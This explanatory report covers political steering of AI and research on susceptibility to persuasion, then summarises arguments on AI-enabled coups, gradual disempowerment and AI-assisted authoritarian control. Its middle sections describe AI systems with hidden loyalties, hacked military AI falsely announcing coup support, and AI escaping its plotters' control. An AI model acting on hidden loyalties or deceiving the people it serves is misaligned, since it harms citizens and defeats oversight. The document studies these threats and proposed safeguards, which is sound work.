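# Political Control of Advanced AI, and Whether People's Beliefs Predict How Easily AI Can Steer Them

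## What it means to steer an AI system, and what it means to be susceptible

Political steering of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI systems by governments, companies, parties or movements to serve their own political aims. It raises two separate questions. The first is which groups can change what an AI system says or does. The second is which users' beliefs or behaviour the system then changes, and by how much. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from huge bodies of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions, write and argue.

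Here, steering a model means changing what an AI system says or does so that it serves a particular group's aims. Steering people means using an AI system to change what people believe or do. Either can happen without the other. A government may force a chatbot to repeat the official line and convince nobody. A campaign may ask a commercial chatbot it doesn't control for arguments against a tax, and use them to change some minds. So evidence about a model's slant or who controls it is not evidence about how easily its readers are persuaded, and vice versa.

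### Where a group can act on a model

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. They first train it at length on text taken mostly from the internet, then train it further to adjust it to particular tasks and to human preferences, and then add limits when they deploy it. A group with political aims can intervene at any of these stages, or it can leave the model unchanged and control who gets to use it.

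Training data is the deepest and most expensive of the four points. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the techniques developers use to make models safe work equally well for censorship, and they compare the techniques by cost and depth. Filtering the original training text takes enormous computing power and access to the whole production line, but a model cannot produce a fact missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later. Chinese companies filter with lists of forbidden keywords, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models. A state can also shape training data without any contact with the developer, by controlling what its media publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models answered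 the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English.

Post-training, the stage after initial training, shapes how a model answers. Human raters compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, or the developer writes guidelines and trains the model to follow them. Whoever picks the raters or writes the guidelines can set the model's slant. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. Post-training costs far less than filtering the original data, but it changes the model less deeply, and Ball and Hackemann note that later training or prompts designed to get around it can undo it.

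The operator's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, are hidden text that the company running a chatbot places before every conversation. Changing them is easy, costs almost nothing, and leaves the underlying model unchanged. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), which tested political steering through such instructions, notes that platform operators and developers have direct access to them and ordinary users mostly do not.

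Controlling access takes no technical skill. A state can approve some models and prohibit the rest, as China did in part when it blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, in 2023. Neutral chatbots abroad make little difference to a citizen who is permitted only one chatbot. The four points therefore suit different actors. A large developer can work on all of the first three, a firm that only rents a model can set the standing instructions, and a government that has never trained a model can still restrict access.

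### Persuasion, conformity, compliance and coercion

People who act differently after encountering a steered AI system may do so for different reasons. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. This definition also covers threats, so it helps to reserve the word for attempts that work through the content of a message. Conformity is moving one's stated judgment towards that of a group. Compliance is doing what an authority demands, whether or not one agrees. Coercion is getting compliance by threatening or imposing a penalty.

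The meaning of "compliance" in particular varies between sources. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, a review of the psychological research, use it for giving in to any request, including a charity collector's. *Compliance and Conformity*, an encyclopedia entry, reserves it for going along with a group to gain rewards or avoid punishments. This report uses the word in a narrower sense, for cases where what a person does differs from what the person thinks.

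A person can resist persuasion and still conform to a group. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) asked 58 people about a local political issue. Of those who then received written information against their view, 8% changed their opinion, compared with 38% of those who took part in a group discussion of 30 to 45 minutes. The sample is tiny, and a discussion contains arguments as well as social pressure, so the difference does not isolate the effect of conformity.

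Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, in which a participant judges the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Students in Bern who were not paid extra for correct answers answered wrongly on a third of those trials. The students then answered five political questions aloud, after the actors had given a randomly chosen answer of yes or no. The share of students answering yes differed by an average of 38 percentage points depending on which answer the actors gave, although nobody had offered an argument. The experimenters recorded only what students said in front of five strangers, so the students' beliefs may not have changed.

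People can obey orders that conflict with their beliefs. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, a man in a lab coat ordered participants to give another person what they thought were electric shocks, and many obeyed. Cialdini and Goldstein observe that these participants clearly opposed the orders, in both feeling and attitude. A poll about whether it is ethical to shock strangers would have predicted their behavior poorly.

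Coercion can even change behaviour in the state's favour while turning opinion against it. Huang (2018), in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, showed 598 internet users in China either no message or one of three heavy-handed pieces of state media, among them a gushing poem about Xi Jinping and an editorial attacking a well-known critic. Those who saw propaganda thought worse of the country and its government, by 0.19 on an index that adds five items scored from 0 to 1. They were also less willing to join a protest, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang's explanation is that crude propaganda frightens people by reminding them how strong the state is, even though it doesn't convince them. The study measured stated intentions in an online survey, and its participants were younger and better educated than the Chinese public. However, a second experiment in China, *Propaganda as Protest Prevention*,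 found a similar split between opinion and behaviour. Hostile official labels did not change people's views of environmental protests but still affected their willingness to take part. *Twisted Tongue*, on China's reversal of its COVID policy, found that heavy-handed propaganda in favour of reopening deterred protest less, because it strengthened the belief that the protesters had been right.

So a population that keeps quiet under surveillance may be hard for a chatbot to persuade, and people who are easily persuaded by a chatbot may still resist threats. Anyone who claims that one kind of susceptibility predicts the other needs to measure both.

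### Collectivism, authoritarianism, conservatism and left-wing economics

Popular arguments about who is easy to control tend to confuse four traits. Collectivism, as measured by surveys of values, is putting the goals and norms of one's group ahead of one's own. Authoritarianism, as a trait of individuals, is a measured preference for obedience, convention and strong authority, and many people who live under authoritarian governments score low on it. Conservatism is attachment to established institutions and wariness of rapid change, though many surveys just ask people to place themselves on a scale from left to right. Left-wing economic views include support for redistribution, public ownership and strong trade unions.

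People often have one of these traits without the others. A Muscovite in 1990 who valued order and obedience and wanted to keep the planned economy was authoritarian, economically left-wing and conservative in the sense of defending the existing system. A shop steward who backs high taxes and distrusts every kind of boss is left-wing and anti-authoritarian. A devout villager may put family and parish before self and want the state to stay out of both.

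The confusion is most harmful when "collectivist", meaning a value held about one's own group, is taken to mean a view about public ownership. Conformity, at least, has no obvious economic leaning, since group pressure in the Bern experiment raised support for both unions and employers. There, 72% of students wanted more power for trade unions when the actors did, against 29% when the actors did not; for the employers' association the figures were 44% and 6%. Collectivists are also not easier to influence by every method. Cialdini and Goldstein describe a comparison of the United States and Poland in which the wish to stay consistent with one's own earlier answers influenced Americans more, largely because of differences in personal individualism. A tactic that relies on consistency should therefore work better on individualists.

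### Susceptibility as a difference between two outcomes

Susceptibility is how much a person's belief or behaviour changes because of an attempt to influence them, compared with no attempt. For a group of people who share some trait, it has a standard formula:

$$t(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

Y is the outcome, such as support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Y(1) is the answer a person would give after receiving the message, and Y(0) is the answer the same person would give at the same moment without it. The difference between them is the message's effect on that person. X is a trait, such as party or age group, and x is a particular value of it, such as "over 65". The vertical bar means "among people for whom", and E means "the average of". So t(x) is the average effect of the message among people whose trait has the value x. Statisticians call this a conditional treatment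 effect, to distinguish it from the ordinary treatment effect, which is the average across everyone.

The variable x can also be a whole belief profile, meaning a person's political views, values and related attitudes. Researchers have to measure it before people see the message, because the message may change the trait used to sort them. A trait is a moderator if the message's effect, t(x), changes as x changes. In the Bern experiment, for instance, openness was the only personality trait with a clear relation to conformity.

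Nobody observes both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, explain the usual solution, which is to choose at random who receives the message. Those who receive it and those who don't will then be alike on average, so the difference between their average answers is an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect. The same comparison among people with the same x gives an estimate of t(x).

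In an invented example, Group A ends at 72 with the message and 70 without it, while Group B ends at 35 with the message and 31 without it.

$$t(A) = 72 - 70 = 2 \qquad t(B) = 35 - 31 = 4$$

B is twice as susceptible to this message as A, although A agrees with it far more. Almost all of A's agreement predates the message, so an observer who looked only at the final scores would mistake A for the more susceptible group.

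If the figures are percentages of people who agree, then only 30 in every 100 members of A were left to convince, against 69 in B. Jun and Lee (2019), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, study a measure called the persuasion rate, which counts only people who would not have agreed anyway. Provided that the message pushes nobody away, it equals the treatment effect divided by the share not yet convinced. That gives 2/30, or 6.7%, for A and 4/69, or 5.8%, for B, so A has the higher persuasion rate even though B has the larger treatment effect. Both measures are valid, but the treatment effect measures change across the whole group, while the persuasion rate measures it only among those left to convince. Anyone who claims that one political group is "more persuadable" therefore needs to say which measure they used, especially when one group starts close to full agreement.

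Chance is a bigger problem in practice. Suppose again that the figures are percentages and a researcher has 500 people in each of the four cells. The gap between the two effects is 2 points, with a standard error of about 4, so the researcher could not tell which group was more susceptible. The study would need around 67,000 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap that small at the conventional 5% level. A finding of "no difference between groups" often means only that the study was too small to detect one.

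The averages also give little information about individuals. B's 4 points could come from four people in a hundred changing sides and the other 96 not changing, or from ten moving towards the message and six moving away.

### Why other measures are weaker

Asking people whether something changed their minds is the easiest way to find out, but it works badly. In 2017 a pollster asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a Republican Senate candidate, and 29% said "more likely". Graham and Coppock argue that many of these people were using the question to say they supported him anyway.

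Graham and Coppock (2021) compared self-reported changes in opinion with experimental results. One test concerned Tony Cornish, a little-known Minnesota Republican whom a Democratic colleague had accused of harassment. Asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants were randomly assigned to read about Cornish with or without the accusation. On a seven-point scale, the accusation changed Democrats' support by only 0.02 but cut Republicans' support by 2.01. Across ten pieces of information and two parties, self-reported change had the opposite sign to the experimental result in 12 of 20 comparisons. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* does not change that count. Several of the true effects were close to zero, as with Democrats' support for Cornish, so a wrong sign means little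 in those cases. But self-reports could also be badly misleading when the sign was right, since most Republicans reported no change in their support for Cornish when the experiment found a large drop. Surveys that ask people whether a chatbot has changed their politics could mislead in the same way.

Agreement after a message is a poor measure of steering because, as in the invented example, it has no baseline. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues in which 47% of people agreed with the thesis of a propaganda article after reading it, compared with about 24% of people who had read nothing. So roughly half of those who agreed after reading the article would have agreed without it.

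Researchers often use belief in false headlines to measure gullibility, but this measure mixes several things together. A person may rate a false headline as true because it persuaded them, because they had heard the story before, because it fits what they already thought, or because they tend to call most headlines true. The choice of headlines also affects the results, since a set in which most of the false ones favour one party will make that party's voters look credulous. The measure becomes informative about susceptibility when researchers compare people's judgments under different conditions. In work by Borah and colleagues, which Noels and colleagues also review, people judged rumours and headlines less accurately when they also saw statements for and against them written by a language model.

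Randomised comparisons also have limits. Most of those on AI persuasion measure opinion minutes after the message, and few measure it again weeks later. Researchers randomise only who sees the message, not people's politics, so if a message moves conservatives more than liberals, the cause may be conservatism, or it may be age, schooling or news habits that go with it.

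## Arguments that a small group could use AI to take power

Rulers have always depended on other people's compliance. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to issue the orders and workers to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle extremely capable AI. If the argument is right, a group that controlled the right AI systems could take over a country without persuading many people, though a compliant population would still help.

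Forethought's argument, published in April 2025, is about AI systems much stronger than those that existed then. They would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could run robots that replace soldiers. In December 2025 Hadshar told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving.

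### Why a coup needs cooperation

Davidson describes two kinds of coup in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. In a military coup, officers use troops to seize power suddenly. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020.

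A military coup can succeed with a small part of the army. Davidson follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting each other and so side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters with a tenth of the troops can occupy important buildings and announce on the radio that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes true, because the rest of the army expects the plotters to win and sides with them. Most soldiers may dislike the new rulers, but none of them knows how the others feel, and it is dangerous to ask.

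The plotters then have to govern. Davidson told AXRP that a military regime in Ghana handed power back after discontent had spread through society, because the country couldn't function well without the people who had stopped cooperating.

AI could help a small group both seize power and keep it. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed during a constitutional crisis if a tenth of the country's military AI systems obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing. Forethought suggests that machines could afterwards replace strikers and uncooperative officials, and eventually the new ruler's own allies.

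The whole argument depends on this premise, which is very hard to satisfy. A half-automated state still depends on the people who repair the robots and run the power stations. Forethought answers that the army needn't be fully automated, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup. That addresses the coup itself but not the years after it, when the ruler still needs a working economy.

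### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought names three developments that would make such a coup more likely. One is AI that openly obeys a single leader. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect this by default, because many people will insist that government AI follow the law. But a leader has good arguments for such obedience. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and existing weapons do not check whether an order is legal. It is also hard to write rules for when a machine should disobey someone with legitimate authority. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a hostile rival rushes to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority.

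An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the people most likely to create one, since they control how the systems are made. A company may use its internal AI to help develop later products, so a hidden loyalty could spread to those products, including ones sold to governments. Forethought concedes that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing. Whether it becomes easier depends on how quickly detection methods improve, and nobody knows how quickly they will.

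The remaining danger is that a few people get exclusive access to AI far better than everyone else's. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Forethought expects fewer companies to compete as costs rise, and cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company whose AI can do AI research might also pull far ahead of its rivals. Fewer people inside that company could have access too, because researchers replaced by AI would no longer need the best models, while a chief executive could still demand them.

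These developments reinforce one another. A president with the best AI adviser in the country could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army.

### Routes for presidents, officers and company heads

A president has the simplest route to taking power. In the scenario Davidson described on AXRP, tension with China leads the United States to automate its armed forces quickly, and the president insists that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. Critics object that this would make a coup possible, but the president overrules them. The plan is obvious, so the president doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist. Davidson thinks openly loyal AI could be enough for a coup by itself. He is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough, which a president would probably use to get loyal systems deployed.

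A leader could also take power more slowly, through ordinary government. States have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Forethought argues that with cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and enforce neglected laws only against opponents. Loyal software could also replace the staff of bodies meant to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions. How easily AI can sway the public does matter in this case, because the leader still has to win elections, and Forethought imagines superhuman AI designing the campaign.

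Officers might use AI to create the impression that a coup has already succeeded. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of the army takes strategic advice from the same AI system. A handful of officers with access to the best hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone that the coup has broad support. This works like Singh's radio announcement but is more convincing, because each officer hears it from a system they trust for advice. If the army already relied on autonomous weapons, plotters could try to hack those instead.

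To take power, the head of an AI company could rely on hidden loyalties in systems the army has bought, or could secretly build a private force with automated factories. Neither has much precedent. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. Manufacturers need soldiers to operate their weapons, and armies buy from several manufacturers. A company that supplied all of an army's robots and the AI that runs them would face neither obstacle.

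According to Davidson, a company has the best AI by default but must keep any disloyalty secret for years, while a president can act openly and claim to be following the law.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He reasoned roughly that somebody has about a 40% chance of going through with an egregious plan before society has put checks in place, and that the plan then has about a 40% chance of working. Together these give 16%, which the remaining necessary steps lower. But he also noticed that he might need to add together the chances for presidents and companies. Two independent routes at 16% each would give a 29% chance that at least one succeeds. Because the result can triple depending on how the guesses are combined, the 10% is best read as a sign of how seriously Davidson takes the risk.

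### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people direct them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. Needing that work means they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

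Companies and governments adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind. As companies and governments need people less, they have less reason to look after them, and people have less bargaining power. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system involved does exactly what its operator asked.

Kulveit and colleagues apply this to states in three areas. Governments that depend on income tax have a reason to keep citizens productive, but that reason weakens if most revenue comes from AI companies. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government risks losing their support if it badly mistreats the population they come from. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law, but if AI drafts and interprets laws, they might become too complicated for citizens to use without their own AI.

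Their main evidence is that states that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. They contrast these states with South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed within two generations. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a state that doesn't need its taxpayers will turn against them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Institutions that exist before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal, which is a reason to strengthen them early.

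Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a democratic government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would still lose power. They would live on the state's payments instead of funding it, so they would lose leverage over the state and it would gain leverage over them.

This argument is appealing partly because people can check it as events unfold. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of national income in the United States has stayed near 60% for over a century, so by that measure the process had not begun when they wrote. They suggest tracking that share alongside AI's share of the economy and its role in courts, policymaking and security forces.

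The fast and slow paths can also combine. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar expects the worst outcomes to come from a combination of deliberate power grabs, extreme wealth and a public that can no longer tell what is going on. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but parties choose candidates with the help of AI run by big technology companies, voters without jobs support whoever offers the best handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy. She also lists reasons this may not happen. For example, competition could keep good AI cheap and widely available, and companies that have fallen behind might catch up with the leader.

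### Who could stop it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that concentrated power isn't a catastrophe by itself, so anyone who uses any of these arguments to predict one has to explain how the power would become harmful and why the available means of correction would fail. The obvious ones are rival AI developers, whistleblowers, courts and other countries. The group might also struggle to control the AI at all.

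**Rival developers.** Davidson told AXRP that a coup might succeed even if other people have powerful AI too. A plotter with exclusive access to the most capable systems would have better AI than the opposition. A president with an openly loyal robot army might not have better AI, but opponents couldn't install their own software on the government's robots, and their AI would have no legal authority to act. So competition between developers protects a country only if its government buys from more than one of them. Davidson thinks two might be enough, because each company's AI could check the other's for hidden loyalties, and one could control a robot while the other had the power to shut it down.

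A case from 2026 gives some evidence about exclusive access. Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected partners access so that they could repair their systems first. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* treats this as responsible, but says it left a private company deciding who could defend themselves. The piece also argues that Mythos made a coup by hacking military AI feel like a near-term threat.

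The Mythos case supports Forethought's prediction that companies would withhold their most dangerous capabilities, but it is weaker evidence of a coup risk. The partners included Google, Anthropic's competitor in AI, and the same post predicts that other developers will soon catch up. Rapid copying makes sabotage easier for small groups, but it also shortens any one group's lead. The hacking route requires an army that already relies on autonomous weapons, and Mythos did not create that reliance. Plotters who crash a country's networks would still need people to obey them.

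**Whistleblowers.** Davidson says a company that told its staff to keep quiet about a planned coup would fail, because employees talk to other people. This is a strong check as long as developing AI takes many employees, so the argument for hidden loyalties depends on AI doing most of that work first. Hadshar worries that AI will also replace the government officials who would have objected, and that the AI will have no good way to report wrongdoing itself. Davidson urges employees to decide in advance what would make them speak out. He opposes secretly altering a model so that it refuses to help with coups, because that is too similar to giving it a hidden loyalty.

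Courts could rule against a president's personal robot army before it is built. Davidson believes the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but it doesn't mention robots, and he isn't confident that it would forbid such an army. A ruling against the army would also need people or machines to enforce it, which is why many proposals would train AI to obey the law directly.

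Filan points out that the law can be too powerful as well as too weak. The United States began as an illegal breakaway from Britain, and an army of perfectly law-abiding machines might have prevented it. Davidson agrees and adds that automating an army means deciding in advance how it should respond to such cases. If California tried to secede illegally with wide support, the machines would have to support one side. Letting them defer to the Supreme Court would allow the judges to stage a coup. Davidson tentatively suggests having the AI predict how the judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, though someone would still have to define good faith.

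Davidson thinks countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at very high risk of an AI-enabled takeover because their leaders have completed half the steps. He puts little hope in foreign pressure. Democracies could refuse to sell these countries powerful AI, but he thinks this would only delay a takeover until China could supply the AI instead. Forethought also fears that whoever took over the leading AI country could then dominate the others, though this would require a long lead in AI. If several countries had comparable AI, a coup in one would still be a disaster for its citizens, but foreign governments could resist its new ruler.

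Filan suggests that people plotting to take power with AI should worry about whether they control it. If they can give an AI a hidden loyalty, they have reason to wonder whether it is hiding another one from them. An executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a one-in-twenty chance of the AI taking over the world. Davidson isn't convinced, because the company may have good evidence that its AI is safe, and if it was going to release the AI widely anyway, it has already accepted most of the risk. He concedes that plotters would need to spread their AI faster than they otherwise would, and that a company worried about losing control might hesitate.

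This protection works only against people who know about the problem. A president who wrongly believes that the army's AI is loyal may still seize power and then lose it to the AI.

A more practical difficulty seems to me the best reason to doubt the company route.

An army will use hundreds of specialised AI systems from many contractors, not one chatbot. The contractors' staff look for flaws and worry about foreign spies. Davidson told AXRP that it might be impossible to keep control of all these systems through one company's AI.

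### When fear of a coup becomes a motive for one

Warnings about AI-enabled coups could encourage them. A leader who believes that a rival faction may use AI to take permanent power has a reason to take power first. The leader may also take a smaller step, such as putting political allies in charge of supervising AI companies and calling this a safeguard. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each supported dictatorships abroad because they feared the other would gain influence.

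Forethought replies that nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people benefit from rules that stop anyone from seizing it. This argument is persuasive to people who might lose, but much less so to a president who already commands the army and expects to win. Such a president might still consider that allies can turn on each other and that very few people can end up in power.

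80,000 Hours lists the concern that such work could backfire among the main arguments against working on the problem, and advises most people to keep the problem in mind without working on it directly. In many settings, Davidson prefers to talk about "system integrity" and checks and balances because "coup" sounds like an accusation. Gentler language may help, but it matters more that a safeguard also restrains the people who introduce it, which an audit office staffed by one party would not do.

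### What the safeguards would change

Most proposed safeguards target a particular premise. The last row of the table below comes from Kulveit and colleagues, and the other rows come from Forethought.

| Safeguard | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | Leaders can replace people who would refuse illegal orders |
| Divide command of military AI among several officials | One person can direct enough force to take over |
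| Audit models independently, with security rules that also bind executives | A company head can create hidden loyalties unnoticed |
| Use AI from several developers in military systems | One developer's AI can control the whole army |
| Share powerful AI with legislators, auditors and all major parties | Plotters have better AI than their opponents |
| Repair critical systems before releasing strong hacking AI | Plotters can hack the army |
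| Put advanced weapons development under government oversight | A company or official can build a private force in secret |
| Require human oversight of critical decisions, and tax AI revenue to support human work | Institutions stop depending on people |

A determined leader could remove many of these rules. Forethought admits this but expects them to help anyway. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, and many people who would take an easy opportunity to seize power would never work to create one. But rules that make an AI refuse too many requests also make it less useful, which gives everyone an excuse to relax them.

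Sharing AI capabilities could also help terrorists or hostile states. Forethought would therefore make most strategic AI widely available but restrict weapons research to a few government bodies that watch each other. According to Qureshi's summary of the interview with Hadshar, Hadshar is enthusiastic about giving several branches of government access to the best AI.

The hardest choice is whether to merge a country's AI developers into one national project. Merging them could reduce reckless competition and protect models from theft, but it would also create the single supplier that several coup scenarios require. Davidson told the podcast AXRP that a carefully designed project could be safer than the arrangements of 2025, which placed few limits on companies or presidents, but that he would prefer several regulated companies to a single project.

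Almost none of Forethought's safeguards would stop the slow path. AI that obeys the law can still replace taxpayers and soldiers, and it will enforce whatever laws a government passes once it depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's role mostly as stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may fall behind others. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

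## The argument that AI control favours compliant or collectivist populations

According to a popular argument, AI suits central control and so helps dictatorships more than democracies. The second part of the argument is that AI control works best on peoples who comply readily, usually because their culture puts the group before the individual. Peter Thiel, Yuval Noah Harari and Ian Bremmer have each made a well-known version of the first claim. None of them makes the second, although it is easy to read it into their words.

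### Three arguments about centralisation

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, debated the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman at Stanford in January 2018. "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist," he said, according to Stanford University's *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018). In the longer quotation in CTOvision, Thiel first says that cryptocurrencies decentralise and AI centralises, then offers the slogan as a more ideological way of putting it.

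Thiel explained himself further in a 2019 talk, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel*. He called AI communist "because it's centralized", and said that Communist China loves it and dislikes cryptocurrency. He also recalled a *Star Trek* episode in which a computer has run a planet for thousands of years and the inhabitants are peaceful but docile. He presents their docility as a feature of the computer's rule, and doesn't suggest that they were unusually docile to begin with. "Communist" here means little more than "centralised", so the word would apply equally to a private company's database and a ruling party's.

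In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Harari (2018) makes a fuller case. He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people, while dictatorships concentrate both. In the twentieth century, concentration was a disadvantage because nobody at the centre could process everything fast enough. Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States. He argues that AI may make concentration an advantage, because machine learning improves with more data. A government that puts complete records on a billion people into one database will, in his view, get better algorithms than one that respects privacy and has partial records on a million.

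Harari's main example of surveillance at work is Israel's monitoring of Palestinians in the West Bank, who are far from a compliant population. He says that because Israel monitors their phone calls, Facebook posts and journeys, surprisingly few soldiers can control roughly 2.5 million people. If he is right, cheap monitoring may be most useful to a ruler whose subjects would otherwise resist.

In the 2000s, Bremmer, who founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, drew a J-shaped curve relating a country's stability to its openness. Closed dictatorships were fairly stable, half-open countries were the least stable, and mature democracies were the most stable. Bremmer (2025), in *Ian Bremmer expects the next wave of technological innovation...*, argues that AI will first flatten the J into a shallow U by making both very closed and very open societies more fragile. As the technology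 improves and a few organisations come to control the best models, the curve could become an inverted J, with closed systems the most stable.

Bremmer sorts countries by who controls their data and models. He expects China, the United States, India and the Gulf states to centralise that control, and Europe and Japan to fall behind. The usual rankings of collectivism would not group the United States with China and Japan with Europe.

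### From centralisation to compliant peoples

Getting from these texts to the popular argument takes five premises:

1. AI makes it cheap to monitor people and direct them from the centre.
2. The remaining cost of ruling then depends on how readily people comply.
3. Populations differ in how readily they comply, and the differences last.
4. Measures of collectivism capture those differences.
5. So collectivist populations, or their rulers, gain most from AI control.

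The claim that AI control favours a population is very different from the claim that it favours the population's rulers. A ruler gains from being able to govern a compliant public easily, but the public may lose by it. Harari, Thiel and Bremmer all warn about what citizens could lose.

### Cheap monitoring and fearful data

Economists have a precise version of the claim about central direction. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners could never run an economy well, because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people who can't easily put it into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this objection by turning local know-how into data that a head office can copy, and by letting the head office process far more data than any human manager could.

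Their model has one head office and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafes in a chain. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the value of a manager's extra effort that remains when the manager works without head office. Let λ be the number of times more valuable that effort becomes when head office directs both cafes together. Central ownership is then certain to produce more if

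$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

With α at 0.2, coordination has to make the effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. The result assumes that head office can use AI to obtain what the managers know. If it can't, the result reverses, and under the model the managers should own their cafes.

A government that studies its citizens' posts learns only what they dare to write, a problem that businesses studying sales records mostly don't have. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) base their reply to Harari, *Spirals of Delusion*, on this problem. Democratic leaders learn from elections, newspapers and opposition parties when a policy has failed. Autocrats suppress these sources and then hope to learn what their subjects think through machine learning. But if a government trains a system on past arrest records to find dissidents, the system will flag the groups that the police already distrusted. The police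 will then arrest more people from those groups, and the new arrests will seem to confirm that the system was right. Democracies make the same mistake, but their citizens can complain about it in public.

Better equipment doesn't help if officials are afraid to use it. China built an internet-based disease-reporting system after the 2003 SARS outbreak. Farrell and colleagues describe how officials in Wuhan bypassed it in late 2019, punished the doctor who first reported a SARS-like illness, and kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over.

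Farrell later wrote in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) that the arguments in the 2022 essay were "better described as plausibility claims". He pointed readers to the political scientist Eddie Yang, who had independently reached a similar argument and tested it against quantitative data. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which the more a government represses people, the less useful information their behaviour contains for training AI. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex in the 2026 interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that a system that learns to censor from people who already censor themselves sees few examples of forbidden speech. It therefore fails to recognise such speech when people suddenly start using it in a crisis.

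Compliance makes people easier to govern from day to day. But if they obey in public whatever they privately think, a ruler can learn very little about their views by watching them. This is a problem for the argument that compliant populations are ideal subjects for AI control.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) adds an argument based on arithmetic. Suppose that one citizen in ten thousand is a real threat to the regime, and that a surveillance system correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of innocent people. In a city of a million, it will flag 99 of the 100 threats and 9,999 innocent people, so only about one alert in a hundred is genuine. The police can investigate every alert and anger thousands of families, or raise the threshold for an alert and miss more of the people they want.

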